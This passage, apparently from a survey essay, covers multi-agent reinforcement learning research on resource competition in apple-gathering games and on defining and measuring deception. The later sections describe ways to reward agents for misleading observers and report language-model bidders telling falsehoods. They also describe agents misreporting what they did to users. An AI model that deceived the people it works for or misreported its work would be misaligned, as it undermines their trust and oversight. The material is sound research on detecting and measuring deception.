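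Between about episodes 900 and 1500, the harvest collapses because the twelve agents have become good at gathering and don't give the apples time to grow back. At the low point, they collect less than half as many apples per episode as they did when acting at random.

The recovery begins when agents learn that, where apples have become very scarce, tagging a rival lets them eat apples the rival would otherwise have taken. They then learn to tag where apples are less scarce, and eventually where apples are fairly abundant. Peace falls steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rise to slightly above their original levels.

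The same agents stopped firing when apples were plentiful and resumed when apples ran short, which supports the scarcity explanation from Gathering. The comparison is less clean than one between separate groups, because the agents in the third phase had also had much more practice. Unlike in Gathering, tagging also spread into areas of abundance. An agent in Gathering with more apples than it can collect gains nothing by removing a rival. In the commons game, a rival eating in a rich patch also slows the patch's regrowth, so removing the rival can make sense before apples run short.

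Fighting helps the group, according to Perolat and colleagues, because a tagged agent can't eat for 25 steps. With fewer agents gathering at once, the others can eat more freely without stripping the map. When the researchers trained another group with the tagging beam disabled, those agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended, and their sustainability was considerably lower.

That comparison shows that the beam matters, but not quite why. Tagging could help by reducing the number of gatherers or by making agents keep to separate areas. One way to tell would be to remove agents at random, for 25 steps at a time, as often as the trained agents tag one another. If the apples lasted just as long, the smaller number of gatherers would be enough to explain the recovery.

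### Keeping others out

Perolat and colleagues next tested whether an agent could learn to hold part of the map for itself. They gave a working beam to only one of the twelve agents, and repeated the experiment with different random seeds. The armed agent learned to control a territory by firing at others that entered it. It stayed within a smaller part of the map than the unarmed agents and collected more apples.

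The apples inside the territory generally lasted, while the eleven unarmed agents usually stripped the rest of the map. The earlier arithmetic of shared losses predicts this, because an agent that has driven everyone else away bears the whole loss of any regrowth it prevents and so has a reason to hold back. Perolat and colleagues note that people have also formed territories, in real fisheries and in laboratory experiments with a similar video game.

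But only one agent had a weapon in that experiment, so it doesn't show that an agent could hold a territory against eleven armed rivals. To test that, Perolat and colleagues let all the agents tag again and changed the map instead. Three of the new maps had the same apples in the same places. The first had walls enclosing separate regions with one entrance each, the second added two more entrances to each region, and the third had no inner walls. A fourth map had single entrances, but the apples in one corner were packed more tightly and so grew back faster.

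Returns were more unequal on the maps where a single entrance made it easy to keep others out. To see whether the same agent stayed ahead, the researchers tracked the later rewards of the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes. On the map with four similar regions, the early leader kept its advantage for a while and then lost it. On the map with one rich corner, the other agents never caught up. On the two maps that were harder to defend, an early lead brought no advantage.

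One explanation is that latecomers on the even map can learn to hold a region as good as the leader's, but the uneven map has only one best region and the leader already holds it. A map with two rich corners would be a good test of this explanation.

Inequality can also last without being tied to a place. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that populations of learning agents can develop a dominance hierarchy, enforce it, and pass it on to new populations, although no one programmed it or added rewards to encourage it. The hierarchies were similar in structure to those of chickens, mice and fish.

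Walled maps are now a standard part of the commons game. In one version in the benchmark suite of Guo and colleagues, each of two rooms has a single entrance, so one agent can defend it. In another, each room has two entrances, so two agents have to defend it together. A group in which one agent monopolised a room could still score well on the suite's count of remaining apples, so researchers studying exclusion would also need to measure equality.

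Some other games reward agents directly for holding territory. In Territory, from *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), an agent claims a resource by touching it or hitting it with a special beam. After 100 steps, the resource starts to give its owner an average of 0.01 points a step. The usual beam removes a player for good, and everything that player had claimed becomes free again. The version in *Melting Pot 2.0* is similar, but a claim takes only 25 steps to become active. Because these games reward holding territory, they don't provide evidence that agents would learn to seize territory to get apples.

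### What pays for one agent and for the group

Four payoffs are enough to describe a social dilemma between two players, but Perolat and colleagues had twelve, so they used a Schelling diagram. Each agent chooses between a policy that tags and one that doesn't. The diagram plots the average return of each choice against the number of other agents that choose not to tag.

An invented example with four agents shows how to read it:

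| Other agents that don't tag | Return to a tagger | Return to a non-tagger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |

Tagging pays more in every row, so it is the dominant choice. If all four agents reason this way, they all tag and get 4 each. With two taggers and two non-taggers, each tagger would get 8 and each non-tagger 4, for an average of 6. But this isn't stable, because a non-tagger could raise its return from 4 to 6 by starting to tag. In a game like Chicken, by contrast, the two payoff lines cross, and a mixture of choices can be stable.

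The diagram that Perolat and colleagues estimated after 3,000 episodes of training has the same features. An agent gets a higher return by tagging, no matter how many others tag, so in equilibrium all twelve agents tag. But the average return is highest when five agents tag and seven don't.

This result makes it awkward to treat tagging as defection and peace as cooperation. The group does better when some agents keep the number of gatherers down than it does under complete peace, but individual incentives lead agents to tag more than is best for the group.

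The diagram also changes during training. After 500 episodes, each additional non-tagger lowers everyone else's returns. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents don't tag, an additional non-tagger lowers the returns of other non-taggers but raises those of taggers. A plausible reason is that taggers can drive the additional non-tagger away from the best apples, while the other non-taggers have to share the remaining apples with it. Each diagram therefore describes only the payoffs between the policies at one point in training. It also treats choosing a whole policy as a single decision, whereas the agents adjust their policies gradually.

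### Whether this counts as hoarding

Agents that strip a patch are overharvesting and not hoarding, since they eat each apple as they pick it and keep nothing in reserve.

Guarding a patch comes closer to hoarding. The armed agent in the one-beam experiment leaves apples on the trees and stops others from eating them. However, an agent alone on a small map also learned to leave apples, which benefits it because uneaten apples seed new ones. Only the firing is aimed at rivals, so "exclusion" describes the behaviour better than "hoarding" does.

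Storing goods would be the clearest case of hoarding, but few resource games give agents an inventory. The most direct test would compare how much an agent stores when rivals are present with how much it stores alone. Hide-and-seek agents that lock tools away from their opponents do something similar, though in a contest between two teams and not over food.

Games in which some goods are worth more than others are also uncommon. A recent example is the orchard in *OpenSocialJax*, where apples come in five colours and pass through three stages of ripeness. Hidden rules set how many points each kind gives and how fast it grows back. The two are independent, so the apple that gives the most points may or may not be a good one to leave on the tree. The orchard would be a good setting for studying whether agents guard the valuable patches, but so far its players have been language models working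 from written instructions. Agents also still eat apples on the spot, so they cannot stockpile them.

### Agents that carry goods

Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in Fruit Market, one of the few games with an inventory. Each episode has five Apple Farmers and five Banana Farmers. An Apple Farmer standing at a ripe apple tree always harvests it at once, but at a ripe banana tree it has only a 5% chance per step. It gets 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. For Banana Farmers, the chances and rewards are reversed. Harvested fruit goes into the agent's inventory, and the agent decides when to eat it.

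To trade, an agent posts an offer such as two apples for one banana. When two agents within four squares of each other have compatible offers, the game swaps the fruit automatically. Agents can't rob or attack each other.

An agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses a point on every further step until it eats. Under this hunger penalty, the agents learned to carry a surplus of the fruit they were good at harvesting. When Johanson and colleagues removed the penalty, the agents carried less than one item of each type on average and hardly traded. They ate their fruit as soon as they had it, so they had little left to try trading with. They also spent much of their time harvesting the fruit they wanted to eat, though they were bad at it.

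To separate these two causes, the researchers ran a version with no hunger in which farmers could harvest only their own type of fruit. Trade emerged, but later. The agents held almost nothing for a period, then began to carry extra fruit about 30 million steps into training, around the time they discovered trading.

These agents kept a stock as insurance against hunger and to sell, neither of which is hoarding. Without such a reason, they kept little. This makes sense for agents that discount later rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, fruit eaten 50 steps from now is worth only about 60% as much as the same fruit eaten now, so storing it has to bring a benefit that makes up for the delay.

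Merchants came closest to stockpiling. On one walled map, apples and bananas were common in different regions, and some agents started in a neutral region. When Johanson and colleagues cut the number of fruit trees in the neutral region to three-quarters or half of the usual number, the Apple Farmers there bought no apples. At a tenth of the usual number, they harvested about 18 apples each per episode, bought 43 and sold 54. They had learned to buy fruit where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive. Local scarcity therefore led agents to hold goods they intended to sell, rather than eat or keep from others.

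Scarcity also changed prices. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the agents settled on swapping three apples for three bananas. With twice as many apple trees, they swapped three apples for two bananas. When apples were rarer than bananas, they swapped more than one banana for each apple. The agents did not have to adjust, because every price the game allowed would have left both sides better off than eating their own fruit. On DeepMind's website, Johanson and colleagues write that the agents react appropriately to changes in supply and demand. In the full paper, they call the results a partial success, because making apples more rewarding to eat hardly changed how many the agents produced.

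The agents in Fruit Market had no way to fight, so the results don't show that agents with an inventory respond to scarcity by trading where others would fight. A version with a beam or a way to steal would show which they prefer.

### When exchange breaks down

Learned trade was fragile. Johanson and colleagues replaced the offers with simpler actions that let an agent drop fruit on the ground or hand it to a neighbour. After briefly experimenting with these actions, the agents stopped using them. An agent that gives away an apple gains nothing unless the other agent has already learned to give something back, so neither has a reason to go first.

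Trade also mostly disappeared when agents lost 1 point instead of 0.25 for each step they walked. When the game swapped fruit only if two offers matched exactly, agents hardly traded in 4 of the 14 settings. Agents with an older learning algorithm didn't learn to trade at all, and half of them never scored better than an agent that stands still and starves for the whole episode.

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) gave agents a reason to spend time together, which got them to trade by dropping food. Their game has four agents and two kinds of food, fruits and greens, which grow in different corners of the map. An agent that eats only one kind gets 0.1 points a step, and one that eats both together gets 1 point. At night, agents lose up to 10 points a step unless they stay near a campfire in the middle.

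Within about 10,000 rounds of training, the agents learned to gather by day and return to the fire at night, but they didn't start exchanging food until about round 55,000. They settled into pairs and developed a routine in which the partners stand a square apart, each drop half a unit of food, then swap places and pick up what the other left.

The distance between them protects both partners. Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent at a time and tried to cheat by taking back their own offer or grabbing the partner's food without leaving anything. In every pair, the partner took its food back in time. Outsiders were harder to guard against, and the researchers stole from seven of the eight pairs when they controlled one.

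In one of the five main runs, two agents ended up sharing a fruit patch while a third had a patch of greens to itself. The third agent learned to drop some of its greens for one of the two to collect, then trade with the other undisturbed. When Garbus and Pollack stopped it from dropping the greens, the agent that usually received them stood in the way of the trade. The arrangement resembles what anthropologists call tolerated theft, where an animal or person lets others take food because defending it isn't worth it. The blocking is also a form of suppression without a weapon, since the agent lowers its rivals' reward just by where it stands. The same pattern appeared in three of ten later runs with unequal amounts of fruit and greens.

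Without the campfire, the routine didn't emerge. When the researchers lowered the night penalty from 10 to 3, agents stayed out late to gather both kinds of food themselves, traded less, and earned less reward overall. With no penalty, agents sometimes gave food away but got almost nothing in return.

Those one-sided gifts came from agents that had more of one food than they would ever eat. These agents occasionally dropped some of it because keeping it brought no benefit. Depriving their neighbours didn't benefit them either, since an agent in this game doesn't gain when others go hungry. An agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to hoard unless its rivals' losses somehow increase that reward.

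### When keeping a larger share pays

*Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that selfishness need not steadily rise or fall as resources become scarcer. The model is inspired by vampire bats, which share blood with hungry neighbours. In each round, one of two players finds food and either splits it equally or keeps a larger share. A player that receives too little becomes exhausted and finds nothing on its next turn. Each player tries only to maximise its own discounted total of food.

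Suppose each player needs half a unit of food to stay healthy, and a selfish finder keeps three-quarters of what it finds. If a healthy finder brings back less than 1 unit, even an equal split leaves the other player exhausted, so the finder might as well keep more. If it brings back 2 units or more, a quarter of the food is enough to keep the other player healthy, so the finder should also be selfish. Generosity can benefit the finder only when it brings back at least 1 but less than 2 units, because an equal split then keeps the other player healthy and a selfish one doesn't. The players must also care enough about the food the other will find later, which requires a discount factor above 0.5 if they take the finder's role equally often.

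If one player finds the food more than three-quarters of the time, then at some discount factors that player should be selfish and the other should share equally. The weaker player needs the stronger one to stay healthy, but the stronger one hardly needs the weaker. Mazzolini and Celani calculated these strategies from equations and trained no agents, so learners might not find the generous strategy even where it gives the highest reward.

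## How deception is defined and measured

Deception depends on what agents believe, but a researcher who inspects a trained network finds thousands of numbers and no statement such as "the north patch is empty".

The usual way around this is to infer beliefs from behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which is about language models, follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what the system does. Suppose a network heads north when it sees signs of apples there and stays away when it sees none. Saying that it believes there are apples in the north when it sees those signs predicts its behaviour well, whatever its internal numbers look like.

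### Deception in causal games

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined this idea formally using structural causal games. A structural causal game is a diagram of a game's chance events, players' decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing which affect which. Because the arrows represent causes, a researcher can work out what a player would have done if one item had been different.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition, which starts with belief. An agent believes a statement if:

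1. it acts as it would if it had observed that the statement is true, and
2. it would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false.

The second condition matters because an agent that always walks north acts as though there were apples there, even if it would also walk north after seeing that there were none. Such an agent has no belief about whether there are apples to the north.

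An agent intends to cause an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. If the agent would do just as well with the alternative when the outcome is guaranteed anyway, it intended the outcome. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that this test excludes misleading someone by accident, and implies that an agent can't intend an outcome it can't influence.

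A signaller S deceives a target T about a statement if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the statement, and the statement is false, and
3. S does not believe the statement.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

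Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller that retreats gets 1 point, because retreating suits it but draws an attack. If it defends, it gets 2 points, so it defends, as a strong signaller would. Every signaller then defends, so the target can't tell weak from strong. Holding off gives the target 0.9 points on average and attacking gives it 0.1, so it holds off. Neither player gains by changing, which makes this an equilibrium. The bluff would fail if fewer than half of signallers were strong, because the target would then do better to attack those that defend.

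When the signaller is weak, all the conditions for deception hold:

- The target believes, falsely, that the signaller is strong. It holds off, as it would if it had seen a strong signaller, and it would have attacked if it had seen a weak one.
- The signaller intentionally causes the target to hold off. The alternative policy here is the honest one, in which weak signallers retreat. If the target were certain to hold off, a weak signaller would get 3 points for retreating and only 2 for defending, so it would switch to the honest policy.
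- The signaller does not believe that it is strong. An agent with that belief would have acted differently on seeing that it was weak, and this signaller saw that it was weak and defended anyway.

The definition requires S to intend T's decision, which is a weaker requirement than intending T's false belief, so Q-learners can meet it even though they have no model of a rival's mind. Suppose an agent in an apple game has learned to walk towards an empty patch, wait for its rival to follow, and double back to a full one. To test for intention, a researcher can make the rival go to the empty patch whatever the agent does. If the agent's best policy is then to walk straight to the apples, it was making the detour to move the rival, and it passes the test without any theory of mind. If it would still make the detour, the definition treats the misleading as an accident. Anyone who thinks deception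 requires a plan to change beliefs will find this definition too broad.

Sahbane and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a policy for deception by testing the conditions in every setting, meaning every combination of chance events. In a small game this finds any deception that exists. But a game with 50 relevant coin flips has more than $10^{15}$ settings, and Sahbane and colleagues suggest that larger problems might need random sampling instead. Their games also last a single step and hold the target's policy fixed.

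The result also depends on the alternative policy used for comparison. If an agent has only considered two ways of misleading its rival and the researcher compares one with the other, the agent could fail the intention test, so someone has to supply a sensible honest policy.

### Scoring each action with a Bayes factor

The causal definition only classifies behaviour as deceptive or not. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) presents a numerical measure for games in which players have hidden roles. It estimates how far each action shifts an observer's belief about the player's role.

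The observer starts with some probability $b(z)$ that the player has role $z$. Players in role $z$ take action $a$ with probability $\pi_z(a)$ in the current situation. If $*$ is the player's true role, the Bayes factor is

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_*(a)}{\sum_z b(z)\,\pi_z(a)}$$

The numerator of $\rho$ is the probability of the action under the true role. The denominator is its average probability over all roles, weighted by the observer's current beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new probability for the true role is the old one times $\rho$. If $\rho$ is below 1, the action made the true role look less likely.

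For example, suppose there are two roles and the observer thinks they are equally likely. A player takes an action that has probability 0.1 under its true role and 0.4 under the other. The denominator is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.25$, so $\rho = 0.1/0.25 = 0.4$. The observer's belief in the true role falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Aitchison and colleagues use $-\log \rho$ as the reward, which here is $-\log 0.4$, or about 0.92. If the player had instead taken an action with probability 0.4 under its true role and 0.1 under the other, $\rho$ would be 1.6, the belief would rise to 0.8, and the reward would be about $-0.47$.

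Because these rewards are logarithms, they are easy to add up. If the player in the example repeats its misleading action, the belief falls from 0.2 to about 0.06 and the second bonus is about 1.22. The two bonuses sum to 2.14, which is the logarithm of the starting belief divided by the final one. Without discounting, and if the observer updates as the formula assumes, the total depends only on where the observer's belief starts and ends. A player that fools an observer and later gives itself away loses the whole bonus. The reward falls to zero once the observer is certain of the true role, because no action can then change the observer's belief.

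The difficulty is that an observer may not know what the player can see. Suppose a player on the red team shoots east at a target that only red wants dead. The shot is a strong sign that the player is red if the observer knows the player can see the target, but it reveals little if the observer doesn't know the target is there. So the player has to estimate what the observer thinks the player sees, which Aitchison and colleagues call second-order theory of mind. Their agents each learn to predict directly what the others expect them to do in each role.

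The formula also assumes that observers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and know how players in each role behave. The agents in the experiment didn't explicitly do Bayesian updates, but Aitchison and colleagues found that the assumption was an effective approximation.

### Paying agents to mislead

Their experiment used a game called Rescue the General, with one red player, one green player and four blue players on a 32-by-32 grid. The blue team knows where a general is and has to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two players. Red has to find the general and shoot him. Green gets points for harvesting trees. Only the red player can see which team the others belong to, so blue players must cooperate without knowing who is on their side.

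Aitchison and colleagues did two groups of four training runs, with 300 million agent steps per run. The first group received only the game's ordinary rewards. In the second, the red player also received the Bayes factor bonus, multiplied by 0.5. In early tests, this multiplier made the bonus about a quarter of red's reward, small enough that red would still focus on winning.

At the end of training, blue players assigned an average probability of 0.707 to other players' true roles when the red player had no bonus, and 0.617 when it had one. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who relied only on the number of players in each role would score 0.659, and conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse off than if it had seen nothing. But the 95% intervals extend about 0.07 to 0.08 on each side, so they overlap and both include 0.659. The bonus probably did lower blue's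 score, though it is less certain that blue did worse than it would have using role counts alone.

Red gained only a little by misleading blue. Red gets 10 points for killing the general, loses 10 if blue rescues him, and gets 5 if time runs out. Deceptive red players averaged −7.21, compared with −8.71 for ordinary ones. Those averages imply that blue rescued the general in more than eight games out of ten against deceptive players and more than nine out of ten against ordinary ones. The difference in scores appeared only at the end of training.

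Without a bonus, red did not learn to hide its role. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be worth less to red than they expected, or that an effective deceptive strategy is hard to find. The green player, which never received a bonus, gradually learned to act less like green, probably because red had begun to imitate green and blue therefore became hostile to anything that looked green.

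*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, calls training in which designers include a deceptive objective "deceptive reinforcement learning" and contrasts it with emergent deception. Red's deception in the second group was rewarded, while green's was emergent. The red result therefore shows that agents can learn to mislead when they are directly rewarded for it. This is a weaker finding than agents discovering deception while pursuing another goal.

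Oddly, the agent that researchers deliberately trained to deceive could fail to meet the causal definition of deception, while green might meet it. If blue's decisions were guaranteed to go red's way, a red player with a bonus might still imitate green to get the bonus. By the intention test, it would then be misleading blue for the bonus rather than to influence blue's decision.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) later raised doubts about whether the bonus helps, after comparing it with plain reward training in three games. In Rescue the General, red won 4.7% of games with the bonus and 10.1% without it. In Avalon, a five-player game in which two spies try to sabotage the other three, the figures were 24.3% and 34.3%. The bonus also did slightly worse in a game about collecting coins. Sane and colleagues explain that an agent that hides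 its role at every step behaves so cautiously that observers notice, but they did not test this separately. In each game the gap is little more than one standard error, so the results suggest only that the bonus didn't help.

Their own method gave a clearer result. It trains a network to estimate how much reward an agent can expect given what the observers currently believe about it, and nudges the agent towards actions that lead to more valuable beliefs a few steps later. The method does not specify whether beliefs should become more or less accurate. In Avalon, a spy benefits from hiding its role from the resistance and revealing it to its fellow spy. A version that tracked each observer's beliefs separately won 55.7% of games when it looked one step ahead. In Rescue the General, looking three steps ahead raised red's win rate to 20.5%, though results varied widely between runs, and looking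 five steps ahead lowered it to 6.6%. Sane and colleagues had predicted something like this, because errors in the agent's estimate of what others believe add up at each step.

This method falls between rewarded and emergent deception. The designers gave the agents a way to influence beliefs, and the agents learned from the game's ordinary rewards whether to use it to mislead. Because the agents trained against one another, it is unclear whether their strategies would work on unfamiliar opponents.

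### A robber and a police officer

Another way to reward deception is to reward its consequences. In Mareddy and Maity (2025), *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, a robber moves across a 7-by-7 grid toward an exit, and only the robber knows which one. At each step, a police officer sees where the robber is and sends one unit of reinforcements to an exit. The robber tries to have as few units as possible at its exit when it arrives.

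The robber's reward has a large bonus for escaping, a penalty for police units recently sent to the true exit, and a time penalty that grows at each step. The time penalty limits how long a feint can last, since a robber that wanders too much gives the police time to cover every exit. Both players are Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.99. Mareddy and Maity shaped these rewards to encourage deception, although no term includes the officer's beliefs.

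The measure of deception is the share of police units that go to fake exits. In the simplest setting, with one true exit and one fake, the trained robber led the trained officer to send 28.57% of its units to the fake exit. A robber that took the shortest path got the same result, as did one that followed a hand-written feint. An officer that split its units evenly would have sent 50% to the fake exit, so the movements of all three robbers helped the officer more than they misled it.

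Adding exits made little difference. With three fake exits, the trained robber and the shortest-path robber both scored 64.29% against a weaker officer. When the exits moved between episodes, the trained robber scored 60.11% and the shortest-path robber 60.14%. A robber that moved at random scored highest in that setting, at 86.21%, presumably because its movements didn't reveal where it was going.

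The measure therefore picks up confusion of any kind. A shortest-path robber, which walks straight to its exit, will often get closer to a fake exit as well, so the officer has to guess. That robber would walk the same way if the police units were certain to go elsewhere, so by the causal definition it isn't deceiving anyone. The trained robber would have to beat the shortest-path robber to show that it had learned to deceive. It did, by 70.26% to 66.00%, when the exits moved and the grid also had obstacles. But the shortest-path robber often crashed into the obstacles, which ended its run early, so the difference may come from the trained robber's better navigation.

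### How much deception adds to the payoff

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) measures deception by how much it earns the deceptive player. Two players repeat a simple game for $T$ rounds, and the opponent learns from how often the player has chosen each action. In the main version, the opponent picks whichever action would have done best against all the player's previous choices. This rule is sensible if the player draws its actions from a fixed distribution. A deceptive player exploits that assumption, much as a pool shark plays badly until someone bets money on the next game.

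The benchmark for honest play is a fixed strategy that the opponent knows in advance. It may be random. Ahmadi and colleagues treat randomness as unpredictability rather than deception, so by their definition a poker player who bluffs at a fixed, known rate isn't deceiving anyone. The deception bonus is the payoff from the best possible sequence of actions minus the payoff from the best fixed strategy:

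$$\text{bonus} = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t) \;-\; T\,u^*$$

Here $u(a_t, b_t)$ is the player's payoff when it plays $a_t$ and the opponent responds with $b_t$, and $u^*$ is the payoff per round from the best fixed strategy.

One of their example games can be retold with apples. Each round, a gatherer picks apples at the north or south patch, and a guard goes to one of the patches or stays at home. The gatherer gets 1 point if the guard goes to the wrong patch and loses 1 if the guard catches it. The guard's payoffs are the reverse, except that when it stays at home, it earns a tiny amount and the gatherer gets nothing. The gatherer's best fixed strategy is to choose each patch half the time. The guard then stays at home, and the gatherer gets 0.

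Now suppose the gatherer alternates, starting with south. The guard looks at past visits and breaks ties by going north.

| Round | Past visits (north, south) | Guard | Gatherer | Gatherer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | north | south | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | south | north | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | home | south | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | south | north | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | home | south | 0 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | south | north | 1 |

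The gatherer gets 4 points in six rounds, so the deception bonus is at least 4. After the first round, it gains about half a point per round for as long as the game lasts. Its visits to the south patch in rounds 3 and 5 earn nothing, but they draw the guard there for the next round. This works because the guard only counts visits. A guard that noticed the alternating pattern would catch the gatherer every time.

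The bonus is zero in games where one action is best for the opponent whatever the player does, because no history of play can lead it to choose another. Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in random games, with payoffs between −1 and 1 and 500 trials for each setting. On average, it was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where the players' interests could overlap, where it stayed low. In zero-sum games it also increased with the number of available actions. This suggests that deception is most useful when interests are opposed, although random payoffs are a poor model of an orchard.

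Ahmadi and colleagues proved that finding the best deceptive sequence is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable turns out to be easy. This holds even in zero-sum games, and even for approximate answers within any constant factor of the best payoff or within $T^\alpha$ points of it for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The result is about the worst case. When the player has only a few actions, an exact method runs in reasonable time, and the gatherer's alternating trick requires no computation.

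Computational hardness makes the bonus difficult to measure more than it hinders deceivers. In a large game, researchers may be unable to calculate the full bonus, but if they know the best fixed strategy, they can still compare its earnings with those of a trained agent. Any surplus the agent earns is a lower bound on the bonus. The bonus also depends on the opponent. It measures what a deceiver could gain, and a learning agent might never find the strategy that achieves it.

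### Auditing agents that talk

Agents that write in ordinary language make explicit claims, and a researcher who knows the facts can check them. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had language models bid against each other for contracts. Each bidder had a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and deadlines. The client saw only what the bidders wrote. An auditor, OpenAI's model GPT-4o, compared each statement with the profile and counted the distinct falsehoods, and three rates summarise the results:

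- The deception rate is the share of sessions in which the agent tells at least one falsehood.
- Deception intensity is the average number of falsehoods per session.
- Deception density is the share of the agent's turns that contain a falsehood.

Suppose an agent takes part in four sessions of five turns each. It is truthful in the first two, tells three falsehoods in a single turn of the third, and tells one falsehood in every turn of the fourth. The rate is 2/4, or 0.5. The intensity is (3 + 5)/4, or 2 falsehoods per session. The density is 6/20, or 0.3. The rate counts the last two sessions equally, although the agent lied in only one turn of the third and in every turn of the fourth.

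The auditor is a language model, so Ying and colleagues had two people check 50 sessions. The auditor and the people agreed closely on which turns were deceptive (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Their counts of falsehoods correlated at 0.89. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that automated auditing may still miss subtle manipulation.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, counts an agent as deceptive if it materially misled the user about its task, its actions or their outcome. The label doesn't imply intent, but the benchmark excludes some innocent cases, such as an agent that relied on a corrupted result it had no reason to doubt. It also counts each deception only once. If an agent says it imported all ten files when it imported eight, the benchmark counts the false statement but not the failure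 to mention the missing two.

Under these rules, an omission counts as concealment only if the agent knew the fact, the fact matters, and leaving it out gives the user a false picture. This is stricter than counting all omissions, since every message leaves out most facts, and it requires a judgement about context that a simple comparison with a profile doesn't involve.

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure deception by its effect on the listener's beliefs. They list the facts that matter in a conversation, each true or false, and have a language model estimate what the listener believes about each fact after every message. Their measure, belief misalignment, is the number of facts the listener has wrong at the end minus the number it had wrong at the start, divided by the number of messages from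 the speaker.

In one example, a buyer starts out with two false beliefs about a house, and the seller truthfully corrects both over three messages. Belief misalignment is $(0 - 2)/3$, or about −0.67, and the negative value means the seller has made the buyer better informed. An older measure adds up how much the listener's beliefs change in either direction, so it gives this honest seller a high deception score of 2.

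Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment, which measures what the listener ends up believing, correlated with the ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the older measure of belief change, 0.67 for a count of deceptive messages and 0.61 for a count of falsehoods. It matched human judgement more closely than the falsehood count, which measures what the speaker said, although the difference was not large.

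### Where the measures disagree

These measures can give different results for the same behaviour because each is based on different observations and relies on assumptions about what was not observed. The table shows how they apply to three difficult cases.

| Measure | What a researcher needs | Silence | Accident | Observer who is not fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-game definition | A causal model of the game, both policies and an honest alternative | Counts if it is a choice that steers the observer | Excluded | Not deception |
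| Bayes factor | Action probabilities for each role and an estimate of the observer's beliefs | Counts if staying passive is typical of another role | Counts | May still count |
| Share of units at fake exits | Where the police send their units | Counts if it confuses the police | Counts | Low score |
| Deception bonus | All payoffs and the opponent's learning rule | No special treatment | Ignores intent | Little or no bonus |
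| Audit rates | Everything the agent wrote and the true facts | Mostly missed | Counts, unless the rules exclude it | Counts |
| Belief misalignment | The listener's beliefs before and after | Counts only if beliefs get worse | Counts | Zero |

The causal definition and the deception bonus can give different answers in the war game. Under the causal definition, a weak signaller that defends is deceiving the target. But in equilibrium both types always defend, so the target learns nothing from the action, the Bayes factor is 1 and the bonus for deceiving is 0. The bonus depends on what the target expects. If the target expected 90% of weak signallers to retreat, the factor would be $0.1/(0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 1)$, or about 0.11, and the bonus would be about 2.2.

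The signaller's policy is also fixed, and in equilibrium the target responds as though it knew that policy. By the standard that Ahmadi and colleagues use, this is honest play, even when the signaller turns out to be weak. The definitions differ on whether a target that knows the odds and acts sensibly on them has a false belief when the unlikely case occurs. Under the causal definition, it does, because it acts as it would if it were sure that the signaller was strong. If beliefs are treated as probabilities, the target correctly believed that there was a 10% chance of weakness.

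Belief misalignment, which Abdulhai and colleagues designed partly to catch deception by omission, can miss it. The measure subtracts the errors in the listener's beliefs at the start, so a speaker who knowingly leaves a false belief in place would score 0. In another of their examples, a charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and lacks a full team. The count of deceptive messages is 0 and belief misalignment is 0.25, and they attribute the 0.25 to these omissions. But the donor already held both false beliefs when the conversation began, so the 0.25 must come from other mistakes the donor made during the conversation.

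The last column of the table depends on whether deception has to succeed. The philosophical definition behind the causal game requires a false belief, so a failed lie is only attempted deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition in which deception is a deliberate attempt "whether successful or not". Audit rates fit the psychological definition, since a lie counts even if the client sees through it. The Bayes factor can be wrong because the deceiver calculates it from its own estimate of the observer's beliefs. If that estimate is out of date, the agent can receive a large bonus for deception even though the observer worked out its role long ago.

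## Deception that arises from ordinary rewards

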